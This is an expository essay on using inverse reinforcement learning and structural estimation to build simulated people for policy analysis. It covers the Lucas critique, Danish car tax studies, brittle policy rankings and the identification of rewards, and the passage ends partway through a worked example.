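# Learning robust rewards for simulated people, and why policy recommendations from simulation are brittle

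## Why a policy that works in simulation can fail with real people

Policy simulation means trying a rule on simulated people before applying it to real ones. The rule may be a tax schedule, a benefit, a central bank's interest rate or a firm's price list. Governments, firms and researchers simulate because experiments on whole populations are slow, expensive and often impossible. The simulated people work, save, buy or drive in response to the rule, and the analyst adds up what they do. The resulting advice is only as good as the simulation's predictions of how people will respond once the rule has changed their situation. One way to predict this is to infer what people want from their past choices, express it as a numerical reward, and have the simulated people pursue that reward under the new rule. Machine-learning researchers call inferring the reward inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).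 Economists have long done something very similar, called structural estimation.

Danish car taxes show why analysts go to this trouble. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The marginal rate on cars priced above about 81,000 kroner was 180 percent before 2016 and 150 percent afterwards, according to *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2019). No deep cut is on record, so a government considering one cannot look up what it would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the case to show the limit of methods that only summarise past behaviour. Such methods can predict a policy's effect only if the policy has varied enough in the past, and this tax had hardly varied.

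In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (2022), Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues therefore used nearly 39 million observations of Danish households keeping, buying and selling cars to infer what those households want from them, then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower registration tax on new cars raised total tax revenue. Combined with a higher fuel tax, it also raised welfare and car ownership while cutting driving and CO2 emissions. Rawat and Rust's survey calls this kind of work "crash testing" a policy, but Rust also co-wrote the car study, so the praise is not independent. The model fit the Danish data well, but cars were very expensive in Denmark when the data were collected, and the conclusion is about what would happen if they were cheaper.

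### One household, and two meanings of "policy"

Economists and machine-learning researchers build a simulated person from the same few parts. For a household that decides each year how much to save or borrow, the state is whatever bears on that decision, such as its savings, its income and whether anyone has lost a job. The action is the amount it saves or borrows. The dynamics are the probabilities of each possible state next year, given this year's state and action. They depend on the interest rate, the risk of unemployment and the tax on savings. The reward is a number for how good a year is from the household's own standpoint. It usually rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.95, a reward ten years away counts for about 60 percent of the same reward today.

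Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, and the household's best choice solves an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, meaning the discounted rewards the household can expect if it chooses well from then on. The reward for taking action a is r(s, a), the discount factor is β, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of being in state s′ next year. The sum is over all possible next states. The second term matters most for policy because it makes the value of an action today depend on the states it leads to. A tax that changes P in ten years' time can therefore change what the household does now.

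Rawat and Rust warn that "policy" means different things in economics and reinforcement learning. To an economist, a policy is something a government does, such as setting a tax rate. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a policy is a way of choosing an action in each state, which is better called a decision rule. The distinction matters because the government chooses the policy, but the household chooses its own decision rule and may change it when the policy changes.

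For example, suppose the household earns 100 this year and 60 next year, and ignore interest and discounting. If extra spending brings less and less reward, the household does best to spend 80 each year, so it saves 20 this year. An observer would infer that the household follows a rule of saving a fifth of its income. Now the government announces a supplement of 20, payable next year. The household has 180 to spread over the two years, so it spends 90 each year and saves only 10 this year. Its current income and reward function haven't changed, but the observer's rule no longer describes what it does.

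### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), presented it as a single syllogism. The equations of an economic model consist of people's best decision rules. Best decision rules change when the conditions people face change. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. His target was the large forecasting models of the time, which had the form

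next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers that describe behaviour, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Analysts estimated θ from past data, held it fixed, and ran alternative policies through F. Lucas argued that θ itself depends on the policy, and that the real task is to estimate how.

His first example is a household that spends a fixed share of the income it expects to have in the long run. It cannot observe long-run income, so it estimates it from a weighted average of past incomes, in which each year gets λ times the weight of the year after it. An equation fitted to this household's spending will work very well. Then the government announces in advance a permanent yearly supplement. The household knows at once that its long-run income has risen, and raises its spending by the same fixed share of the supplement. The fitted equation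 treats the supplement like any other fluctuation in income, so n years after the supplement starts, it predicts only a fraction 1 − βλⁿ⁺¹ of the true rise in spending. With illustrative values of 0.95 for β and 0.7 for λ, the forecast captures about a third of the rise in the first year and nearly nine-tenths in the sixth.

The error from a constant supplement fades, but Lucas showed that the error from a steadily growing one does not. The ratio of forecast to truth settles at a value that may be above or below one. A random supplement that averages zero makes this year's income a poorer guide to long-run income, so a well-informed household changes the weights themselves.

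A second example is the investment tax credit, which lowers the cost of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects business investment, implicitly assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. Lucas showed why that assumption matters. Under a permanent credit, a firm gets its machine more cheaply, but the machine is also worth less next year because everyone else can buy at the same discount. If the credit will end next year, the firm can buy at a discount an asset that will soon return to full price, so it has a stronger reason to buy now. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas found that a credit firms always expect to be brief changes the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that averaged five years off and one year on, the factor was about 4.5.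 He expected a smaller ratio under a more realistic account of how quickly firms adjust. These calculations also come from a model in which firms know the exact odds of the credit changing, so they show that assuming permanence can cause a large error, but not that it usually does.

Nobody noticed the problem because the models forecast well, as Lucas acknowledged. His third example shows how a model can forecast well and still be useless for policy advice. Suppose sellers raise output only when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays steady, an analyst will see a dependable link between inflation and output, and can use it to forecast quarter after quarter. But if a government permanently raises inflation to increase output, sellers will come to expect the higher inflation and stop producing extra, which the analyst could not have foreseen from the earlier data.

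Lucas attached a condition to his remedy. Analysts can predict how people will respond to a new policy only if they and those people share a view of what the policy is. He thought good quantitative predictions were possible for a rule that a government announces and people understand, but not for a string of unannounced, improvised decisions, whose effects he thought no conceivable model could predict. Analysts therefore need to know what policy people expect as well as what they want.

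### Four ways to build simulated people

To predict anything, a simulation must assume that something about people stays the same when the policy changes. The household with incomes of 100 and 60 shows how much the prediction depends on what is assumed to stay the same.

| Simulated household | Held fixed when the policy changes | Saving before the supplement | Saving after it |
|---|---|---|---|
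| Hand-written rule: "save a fifth of income" | The rule | 20 | 20 |
| Copy of past behaviour | The observed link from situation to action | 20 | 20 |
| Hand-written reward, with next year's spending at half weight | The analyst's guess at what people want | −7 | −20 |
| Inferred reward | What past choices suggest people want | 20 | 10 |

Agent-based models simulate many interacting individuals, whose behaviour together produces totals such as unemployment. These individuals commonly follow hand-written rules, which are easy to read and criticise. However, individuals who follow such rules respond to a new policy only if the modeller has written in a response.

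Imitation learning produces a copy of past behaviour by fitting a statistical model to pairs of situations and actions. It doesn't assume that anyone chose well. A language model that plays a citizen is largely such a copy, made from what people have written. A copy can respond correctly to a new policy if its data include similar policies. If some households in the sample had expected supplements of various sizes, the copy would have learned that they save less, but the Danish analysts' data had no such variation.

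The third household recalculates its choice, which is an improvement, but it does so using preferences the analyst made up. If the reward is the logarithm of spending and next year counts half as much as this year, the household spends two-thirds of its total income in the first year, so it borrows about 7 where the real one saves 20. The supplement raises its first-year spending by about 13, compared with 10 for the real household. The simulated response to the policy is therefore roughly right even though the level of saving is badly wrong. This combination is quite common and sometimes harmless.

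With an inferred reward, the household also recalculates, but from a reward that fits its past behavior. The Danish car study takes this approach, which is the most credible one for a policy without precedent. It can still fail in two ways. First, different rewards can fit the same behavior. A household that saves 20 might be evening out its spending, or it might want 20 in reserve for emergencies whatever happens next year. Both rewards fit the past perfectly, but a household with the second would keep saving 20 after the supplement. Second, the calculation assumes the household has heard of the supplement. If it hasn't, it will keep saving 20, and simply copying its past behavior will predict its saving better than inferring its reward.

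### The behaviour gap and brittle advice

These differences need names. Let p be a policy, and let R(p) be the real outcome if an authority adopts it, measured by something people do, such as how much they save, drive or pay in tax. Let Sₘ(p) be the outcome of the same policy in a simulation with behavioural model m. The behaviour gap is

Gₘ(p) = Sₘ(p) − R(p)

The definition of the gap between simulation and reality comes from robotics. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a decision rule's score in the simulator minus its score in the world, on the same measure. The survey traces the gap to four sources, and each has a human counterpart. Simulated households may see the tax schedule perfectly where real ones misread it. They may have three options where real people have thirty, including evasion. The simulation may also have the wrong dynamics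 or the wrong reward. Simulating people differs from robotics in one respect, because an engineer can retrain a robot that falls over, but if real Danes don't behave like the simulated ones, the simulation has to change.

More computing power does not close the gap, because extra runs make the estimate of Sₘ(p) more precise but add no information about R(p). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers own their simulators and can generate millions of runs at almost no cost, while economists must ask whether the data can distinguish the true model from its rivals.

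An authority usually wants to choose between policies. Suppose that a higher outcome is better, write pₘ for the policy that comes first in simulation m, and write pᵣ for the one that would come first in reality. For two policies A and B,

Sₘ(A) − Sₘ(B) = [R(A) − R(B)] + [Gₘ(A) − Gₘ(B)]

A behaviour gap of the same size under both policies cancels out when the policies are compared. If policy A would really raise 100 and policy B 90, a simulation that gives 140 and 130 forecasts revenue badly but still picks the right policy. If A would really raise 100 and B 98, a simulation that gives 99 and 101 is never off by more than 3 but picks the wrong one. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a simulation will give good advice. The error can change which policy looks better only if it differs between policies, and the Lucas critique is a reason to expect that it will. The loss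 from a wrong choice is the regret, R(pᵣ) − R(pₘ), which is only 2 in the second case.

Some decisions require an accurate estimate of the level of an outcome, not just a correct ranking of policies. In their 2019 working paper, Gillingham and colleagues simulated halving Denmark's registration tax and found that the fuel tax would have to rise from 100 percent to about 112 percent to keep revenue unchanged. A finance ministry that adopted that figure would be relying on the simulation's prediction of how much Danes drive. If that prediction were wrong, revenue could fall short even if the simulation had ranked the tax packages correctly.

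Nobody can compute the behaviour gap before the policy is in force, but brittleness can be tested in advance. Let M be a set of behavioural models that are about equally plausible on the evidence, and let pₘ be the policy that model m ranks first. A recommendation is brittle if pₘ ≠ pₙ for some models m and n in M. The test uses no data on the new policy, so it can't confirm that a recommendation is right. Disagreement shows that the recommendation depends on an unsettled assumption, but models that agree may all share the same mistake.

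*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) examines the choice facing a central banker at the start of 2006 who must set a path for the US federal funds rate over eight quarters. In one version, the public expects the bank to follow its old habits and the bank surprises it every quarter. In the other, the bank announces the path and the public takes it into account. Under the usual practice of treating estimates as exact, the recommended path changed shape and even sign between the two versions. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates led to the same broad recommendation in both, which was to tighten at first and partially ease later. The comparison does not isolate the effect of public expectations, because the bank also acts differently in the two versions. Still, a good part of the instability came from ignoring how uncertain the estimates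 were, which an analyst can fix without a new theory of behaviour.

The Danish work provides a milder warning. In the 2019 simulation, halving the registration tax and raising the fuel tax increased CO2 emissions from 2.65 to 3.20 tonnes per person. In the study that Gillingham and colleagues published three years later, a lower registration tax with a higher fuel tax reduced emissions. This is not strictly brittleness, because the tax packages differed as well as the models, and the authors called the first exercise a crudely calibrated illustration. In the 2019 simulation, the distance driven per car hardly changed. Emissions rose because nearly every simulated household without a car acquired one, and because many others moved to heavier models. The predicted effect on emissions therefore depended on who buys a car when cars become much cheaper, and data from decades of high car prices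 provide the least evidence about that behaviour.

Sellers can also respond to a policy. According to the notes to the *Replication code for "Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles"* (2022), the published simulations assume perfect pass-through, meaning that buyers receive the whole tax cut. The code also runs a version with imperfect pass-through, but the team did not publish those results. If importers and dealers kept part of the cut, new cars would cost more than in the published tables, and fewer households would change their minds.

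### Small changes and large ones

Economists work on the assumption that a small enough change of policy leaves people's decision rules roughly intact, although the Lucas critique, taken literally, would rule out almost all practical forecasting. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, studies simulations in which a central bank departs from its usual rule for a while and the public carries on as before. He judges them most credible for short periods and moderate departures. They are least credible when the departures are large, persistent and all in one direction, because people may then conclude that the old rule has gone. Kitagawa and Martinalli accept the same limit, but their recommended path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they acknowledge makes it less believable that the public would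 go on being surprised. An optimiser can recommend policies outside the range where its model of people is credible, so someone has to constrain it to that range.

Lucas rejected the idea that behaviour shifts slowly enough to ignore, calling it "both false and misleading". Some policies shift behaviour at once. When a government imposes an income tax surcharge and says it is temporary, households keep up their spending out of a smaller disposable income, so the share they spend jumps immediately. Slow shifts matter too, because people will eventually live with their effects. His objection narrows the range of policy changes that are safe to simulate with old decision rules, but some remain. Whether a change is safe depends as much on how long people expect it to last as on its size. A surprise quarter-point change in interest rates is probably safe to simulate this way, but a publicly announced,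 permanent halving of a car tax is not.

For a change of that kind, the order of the work matters. The analyst first infers a reward from what people did, then checks whether it transfers, meaning it still predicts behaviour correctly under dynamics other than those that produced the data. The analyst next validates its predictions against real people living under a policy that was not used in the fitting, which is the nearest anyone can get to measuring the behaviour gap in advance. Stress-testing the recommended policy against people who behave differently should wait until after these checks, because they show how different those people could plausibly be. Finally, the analyst reports which policies still ranked first, under which assumptions about behaviour, and how much the authority could lose if those assumptions are wrong.

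## Inferring what people want from what they do

To infer a reward, an analyst chooses the states and actions that describe people's decisions, estimates the dynamics they face, and assumes how their wants lead to choices. The analyst then fits the reward that best reproduces what people did, and inspects it. Inspection matters because the reward accounts for whatever the earlier modeling choices leave unexplained. If the estimated dynamics are wrong, the reward can compensate for the error and still fit the data well.

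### States, actions and dynamics

For the household that decides each year whether to save or borrow, the analyst must choose which facts to include in the state. Lee, Rucker and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Construction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend using the fewest states and actions that still capture meaningful differences. The method assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. If a missed loan payment still affects a household's access to credit two years later and the state omits it, the inferred reward may be wrong. But the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. Six variables with ten levels each make a million states, and each further variable of that size multiplies the total by ten.

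With few enough states, the analyst can estimate the dynamics by counting, for example, how many of the households that had modest savings and borrowed were in debt a year later. Some combinations of state and action never occur in the data. Lee and colleagues filled these gaps by copying the probabilities from similar situations, and used averages where no similar situation existed. These guesses matter little for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions, but a new policy may push people into the situations where the analyst had to guess.

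Households act on what they believe will happen, which may differ from the frequencies that analysts count in the data. Analysts usually assume that the two match, which economists call rational expectations. Some newer methods work directly from observed transitions without estimating the dynamics, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely on this assumption, only less visibly.

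### From wants to choices

If all households in the same state had the same reward and always chose the best action, they would all do the same thing. In real data some save and some borrow. Economists explain this by supposing that each household knows something about its circumstances that the analyst can't see, such as a broken boiler or a coming wedding. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, as far as the analyst can work it out:

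Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The household adds a private shock ε(a) to each action's value and chooses the action with the highest total. How often it chooses each action depends on how the shocks are distributed. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ) when the noise has a scale of one. The household chooses a if the total for a equals some number x and every other total is below x. Adding up over all values of x, and leaving out s for brevity, gives

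π(a) = ∫ e^(Q(a) − x) exp(−S e⁻ˣ) dx, where S = Σ e^Q(b) over all actions b

Substituting u = e⁻ˣ turns this into e^Q(a) times the integral of e^(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. The probability of choosing a is therefore

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b)

Under the softmax rule, people are more likely to choose better actions, but every action has some chance of being chosen. Softmax is the machine-learning name, and economists call the same rule the multinomial logit.

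The same assumption gives the value of being in a state. The probability that all the totals are below x is exp(−S e⁻ˣ), which is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by log S. If the analyst centres the shocks so that they average zero, the best action is worth log S on average. Putting this in place of the maximum in Bellman's equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σ exp[ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

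The outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next year's states. For noise of scale σ, the analyst divides the term in square brackets by σ and multiplies the logarithm by σ. As σ shrinks towards zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation and the household always takes the best action.

Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula from a different starting point. Brian Ziebart and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), started from the fact that many decision rules reproduce the same observed averages. They proposed choosing the most random of these rules, since any other would assume some pattern that the data don't require. The measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). For a one-off choice, let f(a) be some feature of action a, such as the amount borrowed. The analyst maximises entropy while requiring the average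 of f to equal its observed value and the probabilities to sum to one. At the maximum,

−log π(a) − 1 + θ f(a) + μ = 0

where θ and μ are the multipliers on the two requirements. Rearranging makes π(a) proportional to e^(θ f(a)), which is the softmax rule with θ f(a) as the value of the action.

Choices over many years complicate the argument, because outcomes also depend on luck. According to Rawat and Rust, the 2008 version included this luck when it measured the randomness of whole histories, which biased it towards risk-taking whenever outcomes were uncertain. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by counting only the randomness in people's choices. The corrected version yields the soft Bellman equation, so it is essentially the same as the model Rust built in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices.

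The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that the household always does what is best for it, and only looks random to someone who can't see the shocks. In the machine-learning version, the decision rule itself is random, as if people got a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no obvious reason why anyone would value unpredictability. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so data on choices can't show which is right. The assumption that a household's shocks are unrelated from one year to the next is a more practical concern, since a family with a chronically ill child has much the same "shock" every year. Rawat and Rust admit that economists make such assumptions largely to keep the computation manageable.

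### What a 62 percent saving rate implies

Suppose that 38 percent of households in some state borrow and 62 percent save. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two values:

Q(save) − Q(borrow) = log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

With unit noise, saving is therefore worth about 0.5 more than borrowing. If the noise were twice as large, the same percentages would imply a difference of 0.98. The analyst can't estimate the scales of the noise and the reward separately from the data, so one of them has to be fixed.

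This figure of 0.49 is a difference in long-run value, which is easy to mistake for a difference in immediate reward. Suppose the dynamics imply that saving raises the household's expected value next year by 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, that adds 0.95 to the difference, so the immediate reward from saving must be 0.46 lower than from borrowing, and the household saves for the sake of next year. If a new tax halves the future benefit, the difference in value falls to about 0.01 and only about 50 percent of households save. An analyst who had treated the 0.49 as a difference in immediate reward would have predicted no change.

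### Fitting the reward

With many states and years the analyst can't simply read the values off the percentages, and has to search for them. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the reward. The usual method is to choose the θ that makes the observed choices most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

log L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over every observed choice

For each trial value of θ, the analyst solves the soft Bellman equation, then computes the choice probabilities and the likelihood of the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight equals the observed total of that feature minus the total the model predicts. The analyst uses these slopes to choose the next trial value. For example, if real households hold more debt than the simulated ones, the analyst raises the weight on debt. The search stops when the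 totals agree. The maximum-entropy argument starts by requiring the same agreement, so the two methods give the same answer.

Solving the equation again at every trial is slow. With a standard fast method, the computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993. The analyst first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state, then uses those frequencies to compute the future values once. The resulting reward estimate is somewhat less precise, because errors in the frequencies carry over into it.

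The form of the reward is a choice too. A weighted sum is easy to inspect, since an economist can look at the weight on debt and ask whether it is believable. A neural network can find combinations of features that nobody thought to include, but nobody can read its weights. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared the options on a very large scale. In their model, road segments are the states and turns are the actions. They trained it on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million later ones, counting a prediction as correct only if the model's preferred route matched the driven route exactly. In nine metropolitan areas, from Cairo to Syracuse, the results were:

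| How the model values a route | Adjustable numbers, worldwide | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | none fitted | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate number for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
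| Neural network plus separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The study's reported gain of 16 to 24 percent is a relative increase in exact matches between predicted and actual routes, compared with the hand-tuned penalties. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent of trips, or about 16 percent. The 24 percent figure applies only to mopeds and scooters in the nine areas. Overlap between predicted and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69 to 72 percent for cars worldwide. The study did not measure whether anyone arrived sooner or was happier with the route. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them were presumably following Google's earlier advice.

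In the table, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added less than a percentage point. Giving every road segment its own number added almost four points for cars, but those numbers are useless for predicting how people would use a road that doesn't exist yet. So the reward that best reproduces routes on today's map is a poor choice for a city planning a new bridge. Allowing for noise in people's choices also helped. With the most detailed reward, maximum entropy matched 50.1 percent of car trips, compared with 46.8 percent for a method that assumes drivers always take the best route.

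### One reward or several

Barnes and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each region of the world, and accuracy dropped when they used one region's reward in another. They attribute the drop to local preferences, though differences in how well the map describes each region's roads could contribute.

Fitting a single reward to people who differ can distort predictions even when it matches their average behavior perfectly. Suppose half the households save 90 percent of the time and the other half 34 percent, which again averages 62 percent. A policy then lowers the value of saving by 1 for everyone. The single-reward model predicts that saving falls to about 38 percent, but it would fall only to about 46 percent, because many of the committed savers are too far from indifference to change their minds. Lee and colleagues therefore group people whose histories contain similar totals of each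 feature, then fit one reward per group. Using more groups leaves fewer observations in each, which makes the estimates noisier.

### What else ends up in the reward

An analyst can mistake a constraint for a preference. Suppose that banks had refused credit to 20 of every 62 households that saved. Among the 80 in every 100 households that had a choice, 42 saved and 38 borrowed, so saving is worth only log(42/38), or about 0.10, more than borrowing. An analyst who didn't know about the refusals would estimate log(62/38), or about 0.49, and would predict that a government loan guarantee has no effect, because the model already assumes that everyone can borrow. But if the refused households are like the others, the guarantee would raise borrowing from 38 to 47.5 percent.

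In the Google study, the map wrongly showed a stretch of road in Spokane as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the fitted model gave that stretch a large negative reward. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large positive reward. Both corrections improve the directions, but neither reflects what drivers like. If Spokane removed the posts, the model would keep routing drivers around the road until someone refitted it. Barnes and colleagues found these cases by looking up the segments with the largest rewards, positive or negative, and anyone who fits a reward can do the same.

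Beliefs are harder to detect. In the earlier example, saving raises the household's expected value next year by 1. Suppose this is because savings are worth 2 if someone loses a job and nothing otherwise, and the household thinks the chance of a job loss is 50 percent, when it is really 10 percent. An analyst who assumes rational expectations calculates a discounted future benefit of 0.19 instead of 0.95, and infers that the household gets a benefit of 0.30 from saving itself. If the government then publishes the true figures and people believe them, saving drops to about 43 percent, while the analyst's model still predicts 62 percent. More choice data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, but asking people what they expect might.

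Occasionally the analyst knows what people want and can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis, where a server presumably wants to win the game. Given that assumption, researchers can use where servers aim to infer what they believe about their chances, and they find that some of those beliefs are distorted. In household finance, people's objectives are less obvious. Separately, people may be systematically bad at pursuing what they want.

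### Facts the person saw and the analyst did not

The softmax rule allows for hidden facts only if they behave like random noise. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of hidden facts that don't. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that doctors err a quarter of the time, although every decision was right. The mistake would matter for policy if, say, a hospital began admitting more patients with low blood pressure, because the model would keep predicting B for three-quarters of them.

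Benac and colleagues estimate how much would have to be missing from the records to explain the doctors' decisions, though they can't recover the missing facts. They first fit one shared reward to the recorded data and freeze it. They then adjust it for each patient, penalizing the size of the changes, to find the smallest changes that make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. Large changes suggest that the records left out a lot.

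They first tested the method in simulations where they knew the answer. In a navigation task, the average change was 1.2 when the route depended on one hidden yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it depended on two independent facts. In a cancer-treatment simulator, hiding more of the patient's condition raised it from 0.54 to 1.65. They then used real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With all the recorded data, standard IRL matched only 63 percent of clinicians' decisions, and the required change was 5.6. With only the time of each decision, the required change was 13.7. Adding a few uninformative measurements to the time made almost no difference, which is reassuring because it means the measure doesn't simply depend on the number of variables.

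With the patient-by-patient changes, the match in the full intensive-care data rose to 89 percent. The researchers fitted those changes to the same decisions that the changes explain, so the increase isn't evidence of better prediction. The method also assumes that the clinicians were acting nearly optimally. If some of them were making mistakes, the mistakes would show up as missing information. The assumption may be reasonable for doctors, but it is much less safe for households deciding how much to borrow. Still, before simulating a policy, an analyst could use the method to find out whether a household survey explains most of people's decisions or only a few.

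### How precise is an inferred reward?

An inferred reward is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. If the 62 percent came from 100 households, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 0.49 runs from about 0.09 to 0.89. With 10,000 households, it runs from 0.45 to 0.53.

For simple rewards with a few weights, economists have long been able to compute such intervals. For flexible rewards, such as neural networks, IRL methods usually provide no trustworthy intervals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) aims to provide them. It uses the fact that the logarithm of the choice probabilities is itself a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour. In the household example, log 0.62 minus log 0.38 is again 0.49. This reward is enough to compare the values of different decision rules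 under the existing dynamics, without determining which of the many rewards that fit equally well is the true one.

The analyst can use machine learning to estimate the choice probabilities and the dynamics, and then correct for the bias that errors in those estimates would cause. Under the paper's technical conditions, the resulting intervals are valid in large samples. The analyst can also compute intervals for some counterfactuals, such as how well off people would be if they lost one of their options, for example through a ban on a type of loan, and chose again among the rest.

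These intervals account only for sampling error. van der Laan and colleagues keep the softmax rule, treat the discount factor as known and set the noise scale to one. If any of these assumptions is wrong, or if the analyst has mistaken a constraint for a preference, more data will produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. With 100 households, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.89 and just includes 0.10, the right answer if banks had refused some of the savers, but with 10,000 households the interval excludes it.

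### From inferred rewards to simulated societies

In 2017, Lee and colleagues used IRL to build a whole agent-based model, which they believed was the first built this way. They began with an existing simulation in which 700 individuals with one of two traits, such as a religion, move around and talk to each other. Some are indifferent to the other person's trait and others are biased to varying degrees. The researchers used a record of each individual's actions to sort the individuals into three groups and infer each group's rewards, then let new simulated people pursue those rewards. They also added a dead-end state for impossible actions, such as continuing a conversation with nobody there, so that the algorithm wouldn't infer a motive for them.

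The rebuilt society segregated much like the original. In the final quarter of the run, an average of 78.1 percent of the people in each person's neighbourhood shared one trait, against 75.8 percent in the original, and the share of conversation time spent with similar people was almost identical. The researchers then made people in the rebuilt model move slightly farther at each short step, and segregation fell. This change is closer to a policy experiment, but the researchers give figures comparing the two models only for the unchanged setting.

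Dadgostari, Swarup and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Correlates of Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Simulation Models*, simulated 4,000 residents of Charlottesville, Virginia, through 75 days of an epidemic. They inferred a reward for each resident from decisions such as whether to wear a mask, then used the rewards to identify what sort of person each was. This worked better than using the raw record of decisions.

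In both studies, however, the simulated people followed rules written by their programmers, so they had no wants to discover. In the epidemic model, for example, a formula set each person's probability of going to the next planned activity from the shares of people they had seen there wearing masks or showing symptoms. The algorithms could still return rewards because a reward exists for any pattern of choices. A good fit is therefore no evidence that people are pursuing the inferred reward, or that they would adjust to a new policy as that reward predicts.

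Elena Lickel, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes applying the approach to real households and financial crises. Economists increasingly let the households in agent-based models learn their own behaviour, but someone still has to specify the households' goals. In her slides, *Enhancing macroeconomic Agent-Based Models (ABMs) with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lickel argues that several goals are plausible in a crisis, and that small changes to them can decide whether a simulated household pays down debt or defaults. She says the ranking of policies can change as a result, but doesn't give an example. One choice she has in mind is between suspending loan payments and handing out cash.

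The accompanying poster describes the design. In *Enhancing Agent-Based Models with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Macroeconomic Crisis Analysis*, Lickel plans to use the European Central Bank's Household Finance and Consumption Survey, which collects anonymised data on income, assets, debts and housing across the euro area. A household's state would include its income, wealth, debt and housing, along with prices and the constraints it faces. Its actions would be saving, borrowing, repaying and changing its investments or home. Lickel would infer the reward with adversarial IRL, a method intended to separate the reward from the dynamics, and put it into an existing model with firms, banks and a government. She would then keep the reward fixed while varying the crisis and the policy response, so that any difference in outcomes would come from the crisis or the policy and not from a change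 in what households want.

The poster and slides present a plan and report no results. Holding the reward fixed is sensible, and better than adjusting preferences until each crisis looks right. But it attributes outcomes correctly only if the reward captures what people want and nothing else. In a crisis, banks turn borrowers away and people expect to lose their jobs, and either can look like a preference for saving. The survey may also make these hard to tell apart. IRL requires data on decisions and their consequences, whereas a balance-sheet survey mainly records what households own and owe at the time of the interview. The plan doesn't explain how to derive decisions and consequences from those records.

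## What past behaviour can and cannot tell about a new policy

Lickel's plan works only if the inferred reward still holds when the crisis or the policy changes. Even if the survey recorded every decision, the analyst knew the dynamics exactly, and people followed the softmax rule, the plan could give the wrong answer, because more than one reward can fit the same choices. The household that saves 20, for example, may be evening out its spending or keeping a reserve. Rawat and Rust list this ambiguity among the problems that economics and machine learning share. Economists call a quantity identified if only one value of it fits the data and the stated assumptions. Some predictions about policies are identified even though rewards usually aren't.

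### Two rewards that fit the same choices

Take a household that makes a single decision and has a discount factor of 0.9. It can save, which is truly worth 1 to it, or borrow, which is worth 0.5. From the next year on it is either financially sound or in default, and it stays that way for good. The household doesn't mind which, so both are worth 0 a year. Default follows saving with probability 0.1 and borrowing with probability 0.5. The long-run values of saving and borrowing are simply 1 and 0.5, and with unit noise the softmax rule gives

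share who borrow = e^0.5 / (e^1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

An analyst who sees these choices might infer a rival reward of 1.18 for saving, 1.4 for borrowing and −0.2 for every year in default. Permanent default then costs 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, or 1.8 when discounted by one year. The long-run values are

saving: 1.18 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 1

borrowing: 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.5

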